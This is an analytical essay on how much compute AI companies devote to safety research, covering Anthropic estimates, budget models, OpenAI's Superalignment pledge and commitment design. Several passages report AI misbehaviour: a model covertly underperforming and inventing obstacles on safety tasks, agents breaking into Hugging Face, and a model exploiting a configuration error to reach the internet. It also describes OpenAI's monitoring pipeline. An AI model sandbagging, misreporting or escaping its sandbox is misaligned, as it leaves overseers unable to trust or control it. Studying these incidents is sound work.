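*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, gives a total of nearly $10 billion for the company's compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If R&D took 60% to 73% of this, or $6.0 billion to $7.3 billion, and safety research took 6% of the R&D share, safety research would have used about $0.36 billion to $0.44 billion of compute in the quarter. This is 3.6% to 4.4% of the company's total compute spending, and equals $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion a year at the same rate.

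The R&D share is the least certain of the three inputs. Research and training took most of Anthropic's compute in 2025, and R&D takes 68% in Dean and Larsen's illustration. But customer demand grew very quickly in 2026, so R&D's share may have fallen. If R&D's share were 50%, safety compute would come to $0.30 billion.

The periods don't match either. The calculation assumes that the rest of the third quarter looked like the week of 13 to 20 July, which covers only 8 of the quarter's 92 days, all early ones. Anthropic spent more on compute in that quarter than in the first half of the year, so conditions were changing quickly.

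Short-term compute made up $5.0 billion of that spending. If all of this capacity served customers, and R&D used 60% to 73% of the remaining $4.9 billion, safety research would have used about $0.2 billion. This is the most pessimistic case in the table below, and it is quite possible, because companies tend to rent expensive extra capacity when customers are waiting.

| Assumption | Safety compute in the quarter |
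|---|---|
| R&D takes 60–73% of $10bn, and safety takes 6% of that | $0.36–0.44bn |
| "About 6%" means anything from 5.5% to 6.5% | $0.33–0.47bn |
| R&D takes only 50% | $0.30bn |
| The safety share averaged 4% over the quarter | $0.24–0.29bn |
| The safety share averaged 8% over the quarter | $0.48–0.58bn |
| All short-term compute served customers | $0.18–0.21bn |
| Work with both purposes adds 5% of R&D compute | $0.66–0.80bn |

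If Anthropic measured its 6% in chip-hours, converting it to dollars assumes that the safety team's chip-hours cost as much as any others in R&D. Safety teams may get older, cheaper chips, in which case the true cost is lower. The $10 billion also includes infrastructure other than compute, which raises the estimate slightly.

Salaries add to the $0.36 billion to $0.44 billion of compute. Anthropic spent about $1.6 billion a quarter on personnel in the first half of 2026. If safety researchers accounted for 10% of that, they would add around $160 million a quarter, a large sum compared with the compute spending. Grants and outside contracts would add more.

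The ongoing cost of safety measures could be even larger. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, misuse filters use 4% of all compute. At that share, Anthropic's filters would cost about $0.4 billion a quarter, as much as all the compute for safety research, though the real figure could be much higher or lower.

Anthropic probably spends a few hundred million dollars a quarter on compute for safety research, as the company narrowly defines it. A more precise estimate would require figures from the company.

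### Dollar estimates by outsiders

Dollar figures for a company's safety spending also circulate without any data from the company on that spending. The same formula easily produces one for OpenAI. Applying the same 60% to 73% for R&D and Anthropic's 6% for safety to the $50 billion that OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026 gives a safety compute budget of $1.8 billion to $2.2 billion. The only OpenAI number in this estimate is the planned total for all compute, so the result would be the same however much OpenAI spent on safety.

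Analysts who don't know what share of a company's compute goes to safety can only estimate a range too wide to be useful. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on compute, and an analyst estimates that R&D takes 40% to 80% of it and that safety takes 1% to 20% of R&D. Safety compute could then be anywhere from $40 million to $1.6 billion a year. Published estimates often give a single number from within such a range. After a few articles repeat that number, it can seem to have several independent sources even though they all rely on the same guess.

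Before using an estimate of a company's safety spending, a reader should find out where the share of spending attributed to safety came from. If the company supplied it, the reader can check which activities and period it covers. If it was borrowed from another company's figures or rests on the analyst's judgement, the estimate shouldn't go into a budget comparison or a board paper, even with a warning, because people will remember the number without the warning.

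## Setting the size of the budget

Anthropic spends about 6% of its R&D compute on safety research, but it is unclear whether that is enough. One way to set the budget is to pick a fixed share, such as a third or a quarter. Economists have also tried to calculate the right amount from the size of the risk and the value of the lives at stake. Both approaches depend on how much harm another dollar of safety research would prevent, and there is very little evidence about that.

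### Fixed shares

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; final version in *Science*, May 2024) makes the best-known demand, that at least a third of AI R&D budgets go to safety and ethical use. Including ethical use makes this broader than safety research. A company could count work on bias or privacy, and would then reach a third sooner than one that counted only research on preventing serious harm.

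A newer proposal ties the share to model capability. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls for companies to commit a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. The share would keep rising after that.

The 25% figure comes from nuclear power. By the lower estimates, safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of a nuclear plant's capital costs, and ptd picked the midpoint.

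The 205 seems to come from comparing disasters. ptd puts the damage from the Chernobyl nuclear accident at $700 billion. The most damaging AI attack so far was arguably the 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which caused losses of $3 billion to $6 billion when the strongest public model scored 169. ptd assumes that every 5 points on the index doubles the danger, so the 36 points from 169 to 205 are 7.2 doublings, or about 147 times the danger. Multiplying the Binance losses by 147 gives $440 billion to $880 billion, a range that includes the Chernobyl estimate.

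The assumption that danger doubles every 5 points is the weakest step, and ptd calls it heavily simplified and inaccurate. It is based on a past trend in the length of tasks that models can complete, which measures skill, not damage. Starting from $4.5 billion, danger would reach the Chernobyl level at about 192 points if it tripled every 5 points, and at about 231 if it grew by half every 5 points.

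The nuclear comparison has a different problem, which is that a plant's capital costs pay for safeguards engineers already know how to build, such as containment buildings and backup cooling. The nearest equivalent at an AI company is the cost of filters, monitoring and security. Safety research is mostly an attempt to work out what safeguards should look like, and the cost of building known ones is a poor guide to how much that research will cost.

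ptd doesn't claim that 25% would be enough, and says it "seems like a bad joke" beside plans that limit capability research to less than 20% of compute. The argument for it is political. Companies might accept a specific, moderate commitment, and that would set a precedent for stricter ones. On those terms 25% may be a sensible opening bid, but it isn't an estimate of how much safety research the world needs.

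Plans to slow AI development don't always put most of the freed compute into safety. In Dean and Larsen's example, the proposed shift cuts capability R&D from 64% of the company's compute to 19%, and raises R&D with minimal effects on capability from 4% to 11%. Most of the difference goes to serving customers, which rises from 19% to 51%. A company following this plan could slow down a great deal while spending less than half as much on safety research as ptd asks for.

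### Comparing the shares

A third of R&D and a quarter of all compute are shares of different totals. If a company has 100 units of compute and uses 70 for R&D, a third of its R&D compute is about 23 units, and a quarter of all its compute is 25. This comparison simplifies the one-third demand by treating it as a share of compute, since an R&D budget also pays for salaries.

| Rule | Units if R&D uses 70 | Units if R&D uses 50 |
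|---|---|---|
| 6% of R&D | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| A third of R&D | 23.3 | 16.7 |
| A quarter of all compute | 25.0 | 25.0 |

When R&D uses 70 units, the two proposals would set aside almost the same amount, five and a half to six times what a 6% share provides. When R&D uses 50 units, the amounts differ widely, and a quarter of all compute would be half of the company's R&D total. The two amounts are equal when R&D uses 75 units.

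Anthropic's R&D share isn't public, but its accounts set an upper limit. Gan calculates from Anthropic's S-1 that at least 62% of the company's compute spending in 2025, and at least 73% in the first half of 2026, went to something other than paying customers. That spending also covers free users and the company's internal use, so R&D could have taken noticeably less.

The gap is large in dollars. In the third quarter of 2026, 25% of Anthropic's compute spending is about $2.5 billion. If R&D took 60% to 73% of the total, a third of R&D would be $2.0 billion to $2.4 billion, while 6% of R&D would be roughly $0.4 billion.

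The choice of total also affects how the safety obligation changes as a company moves or adds compute. Suppose a company moves 20 units from R&D to serving customers. Under the one-third rule, its safety obligation drops by almost 7 units, even though it now has more users who could be harmed. Under the 25% rule, the obligation stays the same. A rule based on all compute makes it harder to shrink the obligation by accident, but a company with a booming product would have to expand safety research as fast as its sales, whether or not it has the researchers to do the work.

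Both rules also need a definition of safety. The invented company Fennick spent 4.8% of its R&D compute on safety under the narrow definition and 25% under the broad one. To reach a third, it would have to multiply its safety compute by seven under the narrow definition but increase it by only a third under the broad one, and much of that increase could come from monitoring more agents.

Fixed shares are easy to explain and, unlike a fixed dollar budget, they grow with the company. But a share set at one third stays the same whether the chance of disaster is 1% or 50%, and whether the safety teams have run out of chips or out of ideas.

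### What society should be willing to pay

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Stanford economist Jones (2025) tries to derive a figure from the value that US government agencies put on a life when they write safety rules, about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than US GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, people could spread the cost by paying 5% to 10% of their income each year.

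That would be the answer if money could remove the whole risk. To allow for the possibility that it can't, Jones uses this formula:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Risk is the probability of extinction, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. Jones's cautious inputs are an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a value of life of 180 years (about $10 million divided by annual consumption of $56,000). Their product is 0.018, so it could be worth spending about 1.8% of GDP.

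In the full model, each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the last. In the baseline, half of the 1% risk can't be removed however much is spent, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The danger arrives after ten years, when someone now aged 40 has fewer years to lose, so the value of life drops from 180 years of consumption to about 120.

For small amounts of spending, the best share is roughly what people would pay to remove the removable risk, minus a correction for how hard it is to remove:

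s ≈ (0.5 × 1% × 120) − 1 ÷ (0.5 × 10) = 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40

The shortcut is accurate only for small amounts, and 40% of GDP is not small, so Jones solves the full equation by computer. The answer is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. In the model, this spending is worthwhile only because a reduction of a third of a percentage point, multiplied by everyone alive, amounts to a great many lives.

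Jones then changes one input at a time:

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

When safety spending works badly, the best budget is 7.2%. It rises to 15.8% when spending works moderately well, then falls to 12.5% when it works very well, because reducing the risk takes less money. So evidence that safety research is productive may or may not support a larger budget, depending on how much of the removable risk is left.

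Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, such as an extinction risk from AI of anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In a third of the runs, however, the best amount was zero. This happens when effectiveness × years × willingness to pay is less than 1. In the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. With a risk of 0.1% instead of 1%, it falls to 0.3, and the best budget is zero.

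The 8.1% figure is an average across runs, each of which finds the best budget for someone who knows the true risk and the true effectiveness. A government has to choose a single amount without knowing either, and the best choice under uncertainty isn't generally the average of the best choices under certainty.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses a second economic model and finds that a planner acting for everyone's benefit would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid existential risk, even at the low probabilities associated with the AI researcher Yann LeCun. This figure assumes that the sacrifice would eliminate the risk for certain, which no research programme can guarantee. Jones's figures allow for protection that mostly fails.

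Growiec and Prettner call the current underinvestment "colossal" and cite an estimate that 1% to 3% of AI publications are about safety. A share of publications can't be compared with a share of consumption, but comparing dollar amounts probably supports the same conclusion. One percent of US GDP is about $290 billion a year, while Anthropic's safety research, by the estimate above, uses less than $2 billion of compute.

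That $290 billion is also about seven times what Anthropic spends on all its compute. Jones's result can't set a company's budget because it is an amount for a whole country, and the model doesn't include companies. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips and use the money for safety research.

### How one developer could divide its compute

Gan's model is closer to the choice a company faces, because it starts with one developer and one stock of compute. At "full speed", 50% of the compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. In the model, a regulator wants more safety research and has to decide whether to take the compute from capability research or from customers.

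The model covers 18 months, beginning when AI can fully automate coding and ending when AI outperforms the best human experts at practically everything. The company's compute doubles every six months.

The pace of capability research is proportional to the square root of the compute it gets. If its share of compute halves, the pace falls to about 71% of what it was (1 ÷ √2). Finishing then takes 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is this short because the company's total compute keeps growing.

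Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. Half of this learning happens without dedicated compute, for example when staff study models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute, so doubling that share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning overall by about a fifth.

The danger is that people permanently lose control of AI. Part of this risk grows each month, because a dangerous model has more chances to do harm the longer it runs. The rest comes with each gain in capability, however slowly the company makes it. Slowing down increases the first part and doesn't change the second, but it gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability.

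In the main case, the regulator lets customers lose at most 11.5% of the value of the service they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. Because value grows with the square root of compute, cutting customers' share of compute from 45% to 35.2% reduces the value they receive by only 11.5%. The freed compute goes to safety, raising its share from 5% to 14.8%.

With that share held constant, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If customers give up the same total amount but more of it early, the probability falls to 51%. Gan's best schedule starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research and returns to 5% by the halfway point in capability. Customers lose less when chips are taken from them early, because models are weaker then, and what researchers learn early protects everything that comes later. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead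 of 75%, the same approach reduces it to 14%.

### Who should give up the chips

Gan mainly asks whether the extra safety compute should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from research looks better for safety. In the main case, moving a point of compute from research reduces danger 25% more than moving a point from customers, because slowing that research gives safety work more time.

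It can also leave customers worse off in the end. After the 18 months, capability research no longer needs its half of the chips. If those chips can serve customers straight away, each month of delay postpones a big expansion in service. A delay harms customers much less if the chips can't serve them, perhaps because the company built the chips into systems designed for training.

Which chips should go to safety research depends on how much of the company's compute customers can use after the finish. Gan puts this funding threshold at 63.5%. Above it, taking chips from customers sacrifices less than taking them from capability research. For example, customers would have 95% if they could use everything capability research released, so the chips should come from them. Below the threshold, as when customers could use only their original 45%, capability research should give up chips too.

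The threshold is the same whether the full-speed risk is 75% or 25%, so two directors who disagree about the danger could still agree on where the chips should come from. They would also have to agree on other assumptions, such as how quickly customers' satisfaction levels off. If it levels off faster than the square root implies, taking chips from customers hurts sooner, and the threshold can rise above 100%. In that case, research should contribute whatever customers can use later.

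The best source of extra safety compute also depends on how compute is currently split between research and customers. When research already has more than 64%, losing a percentage point barely slows it, and research is the better source in every case. Anthropic's figure was just below that threshold in 2025, at 62%, but is above it for the first half of 2026, at 73%. Gan therefore concludes that Anthropic should take the extra compute from capability work instead of from customers it is already rationing. This conclusion is less firm than it sounds, because both figures include free users and internal use, and Anthropic's research share could still be under 64%.

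### How far to trust the model

The fall from 75% to 51% is an illustration, not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example" in a blog post about regulation. In the same post, AI Futures Project guessed that strict safety rules could bring the risk down to around 40%. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would have the same effect, and calculates how productive safety research would have to be for that to be true.

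The model's most important input for a budget, the usefulness of safety research, therefore comes from an illustrative number about something else. The calculation provides no way to tell whether 40% is right, but if AI Futures Project had written 60% instead, safety research would look much less productive in the model, and more compute for it would achieve less.

The model also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months, for instance because a very capable AI that is still under control helps to keep its successors safe. When Gan drops that assumption in one test, a constant allocation with the same 11.5% limit leaves a 99.25% probability of catastrophe. That budget is clearly inadequate, though the advice about who should pay hardly changes.

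Even so, the model helps identify what people disagree about, such as timing. ptd would raise the safety share as models improve, reaching 25% at 205 on the index. AI Futures Project's forecasting model places AI that outperforms top experts at about 210, so ptd's share would reach 25% near the end of Gan's 18 months, long after Gan's best schedule has returned to 5%.

The case for waiting is that better models will be better at safety research. AI Futures Project wants most of the slowdown to come late, when the risk is highest and there are smarter AIs to help. Gan accepts that better AI help could reverse his result. Safety's share would rise relative to customers' share only if safety research became more than about three times as productive over the 18 months, and even that might not be enough. The argument over timing therefore depends partly on how good AI systems are at safety research,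 which researchers have started to measure.

### What another unit of safety money buys

Gan's assumptions give a rough picture of how returns might diminish. In the table, capability research stays at 50%, and all the extra safety compute is taken from customers at a constant rate. The 25% row applies his equations to the share ptd proposes.

| Safety's share of all compute | Modelled probability of catastrophe | Fall per extra point of compute |
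|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | – |
| 14.8% | 58% | 1.8 points |
| 25% | 46% | 1.2 points |
| 31% | 41% | 0.9 points |
| 46% | 31% | 0.7 points |

The last points of compute reduce risk less than half as much as the first, but still by a lot, because the starting risk is so high. These results follow from the square root and the 40% guess. Actual returns could run out much sooner, or increase for a while if a project needs a minimum number of chips to work.

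The best direct evidence on automated safety research comes from an August 2026 experiment at Anthropic, which Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues describe in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents work as researchers on ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

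For this sort of problem, a company can now get more safety results by using more compute, without hiring many more people. But researchers could already measure the failures studied. An agent can try a hundred methods overnight if there is a test to show which one worked. There is no such test for a failure nobody has noticed, or for a model that behaves well only because it knows it is being tested. The models were also small, so a method that worked on them might not work on a frontier model.

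Deciding which research to do is harder to automate. In *TASTE*, also from August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' verdict 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and they estimated that humans would manage 77%. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, newer models did no better than chance. A company that gave its agents six times the compute might get many more experiments but still need people to choose which ones are worth running.

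Agents may also put less effort into safety work. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model had abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles on some safety projects. On matched coding tasks the company later gave it, Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was described as capability research and about 10% when described as safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

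If output rises in proportion to compute, OpenAI would need 1.6 times as much compute (16 ÷ 10) to get the same amount of safety work as capability work from Astra. A 6% safety share would then produce only as much work as a 3.75% share should. OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed the problem, so a manager looking only at chip-hours would not have noticed it.

The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and some of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, would trouble people too. OpenAI says openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. A refusal would at least have let the company give the work to someone else. The gap grew during training, and OpenAI hasn't found the exact cause, so other companies have reason to run the same comparison on their own models before putting more compute into automated safety research.

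### Staff as the limit

The supply of skilled researchers limits how quickly a safety budget can grow. Fennick's 60 safety researchers use $96 million of compute a year, or $1.6 million each. If Fennick gave safety research a third of its $2 billion R&D compute, the total would be $667 million, and each of the 60 researchers would have to find a good use for about $11 million. To keep compute at $1.6 million per researcher, Fennick would need about 417 safety researchers out of its 1,000 staff.

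The company could retrain capability researchers, who already know how to run large experiments. This would also slow capability research, by taking people from it rather than chips, and Gan's model omits that slowdown. Agents could do some of the additional work on problems with a clear test. On other problems, a sudden sixfold increase would probably go to larger versions of experiments the team was already running, and perhaps to a lot of work that is hard to distinguish from product development.

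Growing in stages would avoid some of this waste. AI Futures Project would first require companies to devote about 5% of their compute to safety, a share low enough to do little harm even if they used all of it for capability work. It would adjust the rules until the research was improving safety without advancing capabilities too much, and only then raise the share to something like 25%. But if the dangerous period lasts 18 months, a company that takes a year to learn how to use its budget will miss the part when, on Gan's reasoning, the money would have done the most good.

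A company can learn something about returns sooner by asking its safety teams what they would drop with 20% less compute and what they would add with 50% more. Suppose Fennick's loss-of-control team would drop a test of whether its newest model hides mistakes, while its interpretability team would drop a third repeat of an old experiment. Fennick should move chips from the second team to the first before debating the total budget. If every team would have to drop important work and has a project ready that its current staff could run, the budget is too small, whatever its share of the company's compute. If the teams can't say what they would do with the extra chips, Fennick should spend any additional money on hiring.

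## Turning a budget into a commitment that holds

A company can approve a safety budget and still fail to deliver it. Managers hand out chips a few weeks or months at a time, and each allocation can favour a product launch without anyone deciding to cut safety research. This seems to have happened at OpenAI after it made the industry's best-known promise to fund safety research.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

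In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to this problem.

This sounded like a huge amount. Leike posted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). The South China Morning Post described it as 20% of the compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years". Leaving out the words "to date" makes the promised amount seem to grow as OpenAI acquires more compute.

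Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six anonymous people familiar with the team's work, who said OpenAI never gave it the promised compute. The team got far less, through an ordinary budget that the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between budget meetings could ask for "flex" compute, but managers routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of chips held back its more ambitious ideas.

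Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and a staff revolt brought Altman back. Sutskever never returned to work, so the team lost the only person with enough influence to argue for its chips. Another source said the problems had existed from the start. On either account, the team had to keep persuading senior managers to give it compute, even though the company had signed off on a promise to provide it.

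Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". OpenAI moved the roughly 25 remaining members to other work. In 2026 the New Yorker reported that the team had received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute.

In a letter published that July, five US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge and, if not, what percentage of its compute went to safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). OpenAI replied that it would keep its promise over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Because OpenAI said yes, the question about the percentage no longer applied.

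Altman then posted that OpenAI had committed "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company", as NDTV (2024) reported. This version omits "secured to date", which makes the promise sound larger, but it also counts many more activities, which makes the promise easier to keep. The original announcement partly supports Altman, since it said OpenAI expected "many teams to contribute", but it was referring to contributions to controlling superintelligent AI. It described the new team's work as additional to OpenAI's existing work on misuse, bias and the safety of current models. A misuse filter for ChatGPT, which would count towards the 20% in Altman's post, is therefore hard to count towards the 20% that Sutskever and Leike announced.

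### How much compute the pledge meant

One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

Suppose OpenAI used 100 units of compute in the first year and its capacity then tripled every year, to 300, 900 and 2,700 units. The table shows how many units safety research would receive, with its share of that year's compute in brackets.

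| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units, spread evenly | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) | 20 |
| 20 units, mostly in the last year | 1.5 (1.5%) | 1.5 (0.5%) | 1.5 (0.2%) | 15.5 (0.6%) | 20 |
| 20 units every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 80 |
| A fifth of each year's compute | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 540 (20%) | 800 |

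OpenAI's pledge provides 40 times as much compute under the most generous reading as under the least generous. If OpenAI meant 20 units in total, it pledged 0.5% of the 4,000 units it would use over the four years.

OpenAI's computing capacity, measured by the electrical power it draws, roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) gives it as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. A fifth of a year's computing at the 2023 level is 0.04 gigawatt-years, which OpenAI's chips would use in about eight days at the 2025 level.

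The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI may still be able to keep the literal promise, or may already have kept it. The New Yorker's figure of 1% to 2% is well below the 5% that an even schedule would provide in the first year, but it is consistent with a schedule that leaves most of the compute until the end. That delay would still have defeated much of the purpose, because a team can't use chips in 2027 to run an experiment it gave up in 2024.

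### Monitoring and its separate 20%

OpenAI announced another 20% figure in August 2026. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early tests then suggested that its unreleased Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold.

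OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models that use tools. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass possible problems to AI investigators that use more compute. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

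OpenAI estimates that its new safety monitoring requires compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", though the figure varies a lot between tasks. Inference here includes running models during training and internal tests, as well as answering customers. A spokesperson said the cost reflects internal research and that OpenAI won't pass it on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

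The two 20% figures measure different things. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of its compute to research. The 2026 figure is the extra compute used for ongoing safety monitoring, as a share of the inference OpenAI monitors. Monitoring 30 units of inference takes about 6 more units, and monitoring 60 takes about 12.

The Next Web notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much of its compute it monitors, so outsiders can't convert the overhead into a share of total compute. That share would be at most about 17%, because a company that monitored all 100 units of its compute would use another 20 for monitoring, out of a total of 120.

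Under Altman's broader wording, monitoring could count towards the 2023 pledge. In the example above, the least generous reading requires 20 units of compute over four years. Monitoring 100 units of inference, less than 4% of the fourth year's compute, would use all 20. OpenAI could then keep its promise without doing any of the research it set up the Superalignment team to do.

Monitoring is also much easier to protect from cuts than Superalignment's compute was. OpenAI requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. A team that wants to train such a model therefore has to find the compute for monitoring too, whereas OpenAI could train its next model without first giving Superalignment its chips.

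A company can protect research in the same way by making a large training run wait for particular safety experiments. OpenAI did something similar in August, when it kept its largest run on hold while it used smaller ones to test its safeguards and gather evidence about the model's behaviour. The approach works best when the experiments have a clear end, so it is less suited to a continuing programme like interpretability.

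A pause can also free some compute. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had shifted resources towards safety. The freed compute is probably a small share of the year's total. If the paused training normally used a fifth of R&D compute, and all of that went to safety research for two weeks, it would amount to about 0.8% of the year's R&D compute.

OpenAI paused training again in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days. A company can't base research hiring on chips that become available for only 11 days after an accident.

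### What a commitment has to specify

Fennick, a fictional company, spends 4.8% of its $2 billion R&D compute budget on safety research. It wants to raise that share to 6%, or $120 million, and promise it publicly. The table compares OpenAI's pledge with terms Fennick could adopt.

| Choice | OpenAI's pledge | Fennick's commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Compute "secured to date" | R&D compute in the current quarter |
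| Unit | None | Computing power, adjusted for the type of chip |
| Period | Four years, with no schedule | Every quarter |
| Definition | Controlling superintelligent AI; in 2024, all safety efforts | Research whose main purpose is to prevent harm |
| Who decides in a shortage | Senior managers, in practice | A board committee, in writing |
| Unspent compute | No rule | Available for two more quarters, then offered to outside researchers |
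| Who checks | Nobody named | The finance department quarterly and an outside auditor yearly |

The unit used to measure compute matters because a new chip can do several times as much work as an old one. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that the company's computing power grew about fourfold a year because the hardware became more efficient. With fourfold growth, the evenly spread pledge would shrink to 0.08% of compute by the fourth year, compared with 0.2% under threefold growth.

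Counting chip-hours also lets a company meet its target with its slowest chips. Suppose Fennick has 1,000 old chips and 1,000 new ones. Epoch AI compares chips with an Nvidia model, the H100, by the number of basic operations each can perform per second. If an old chip equals 0.3 of an H100 and a new one equals 2.5, Fennick has the equivalent of 2,800 H100s. It could give its safety team 400 old chips and truthfully report that the team had 20% of the company's chips, but the team would have only 4% of the computing power.

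Adjusting for speed isn't enough if the safety team needs to study the largest models. Friar says OpenAI trains frontier models on premium hardware and uses cheaper infrastructure for high-volume work. Fennick should therefore promise its safety team some time on the systems it uses to train its best models.

The rule for shortages is probably the most important of these choices, because other teams only try to take the safety team's chips when chips are scarce. At OpenAI, Superalignment had to ask for extra compute, and the managers who refused were also responsible for other research and products. Fennick should instead let the safety team keep its allocation unless someone else makes a successful case for taking it. A manager who needs the chips for a launch would have to explain to a board committee what the safety team would stop doing and when it would get the compute back.

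OpenAI set a priority of this kind in August 2026, when many Astra projects had to wait for engineers to move them into more secure computing environments. The company moved safety and alignment work first, but this did not guarantee that work any particular amount of compute.

If the safety team lends compute, it should get back the same share of the company's compute, not the same number of units. Suppose Fennick's capacity is tripling every year and the team gives up 10 units for two quarters. Total capacity grows by about 73% in that time (√3 ≈ 1.73), so Fennick would have to return about 17 units to restore the same share, and even this wouldn't make up for the delay.

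A company also needs a rule for unused compute, because it can't store chip-hours. If an allocation expires at the end of the quarter, managers have a reason to approve projects slowly, and researchers have a reason to run pointless experiments in the last week. If it never expires, the company can put off its promise for years. A two-quarter limit gives a delayed project time to recover, and offering any remaining compute to outside researchers stops the company from getting the chips back by waiting.

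To show whether it kept its promise, Fennick should record how much compute the safety team requested, how much managers approved and how much the team used. If the team requested 50 units, received 20 and used 20, reporting only that it used its whole allocation would hide the shortage. Anyone questioning the company should ask for these figures whether or not it says it is keeping its promise, which the senators' letter did not do. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes a trial in which four outside organizations assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. An auditor could use similar access to check an allocation.

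Fennick also has to decide who can change the promise. Anthropic agreed to pause development if it found certain capabilities in its models, but it softened that language in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Companies can do this fairly easily because most of these commitments are voluntary. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated safety frameworks, which are plans for managing risks from more capable models. Fennick could require a vote of the full board and three months' public notice before any change. The board could still abandon the promise, but staff and customers would have time to object.

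### Fixed shares, fixed sums and thresholds

Fennick could promise a share of its compute, a ring-fenced sum (money it can't use for anything else), or a budget that rises when its models become more dangerous. Suppose its models pass a danger threshold at the start of the second year, and its R&D compute spending rises from $2 billion to $6 billion that year, then falls to $1 billion when customers leave.

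| Annual safety compute budget | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% of R&D compute | $120m | $360m | $60m |
| A ring-fenced $120m | $120m | $120m | $120m |
| Whichever of these is larger | $120m | $360m | $120m |
| 6%, rising to 15% past the threshold | $120m | $900m | $150m |

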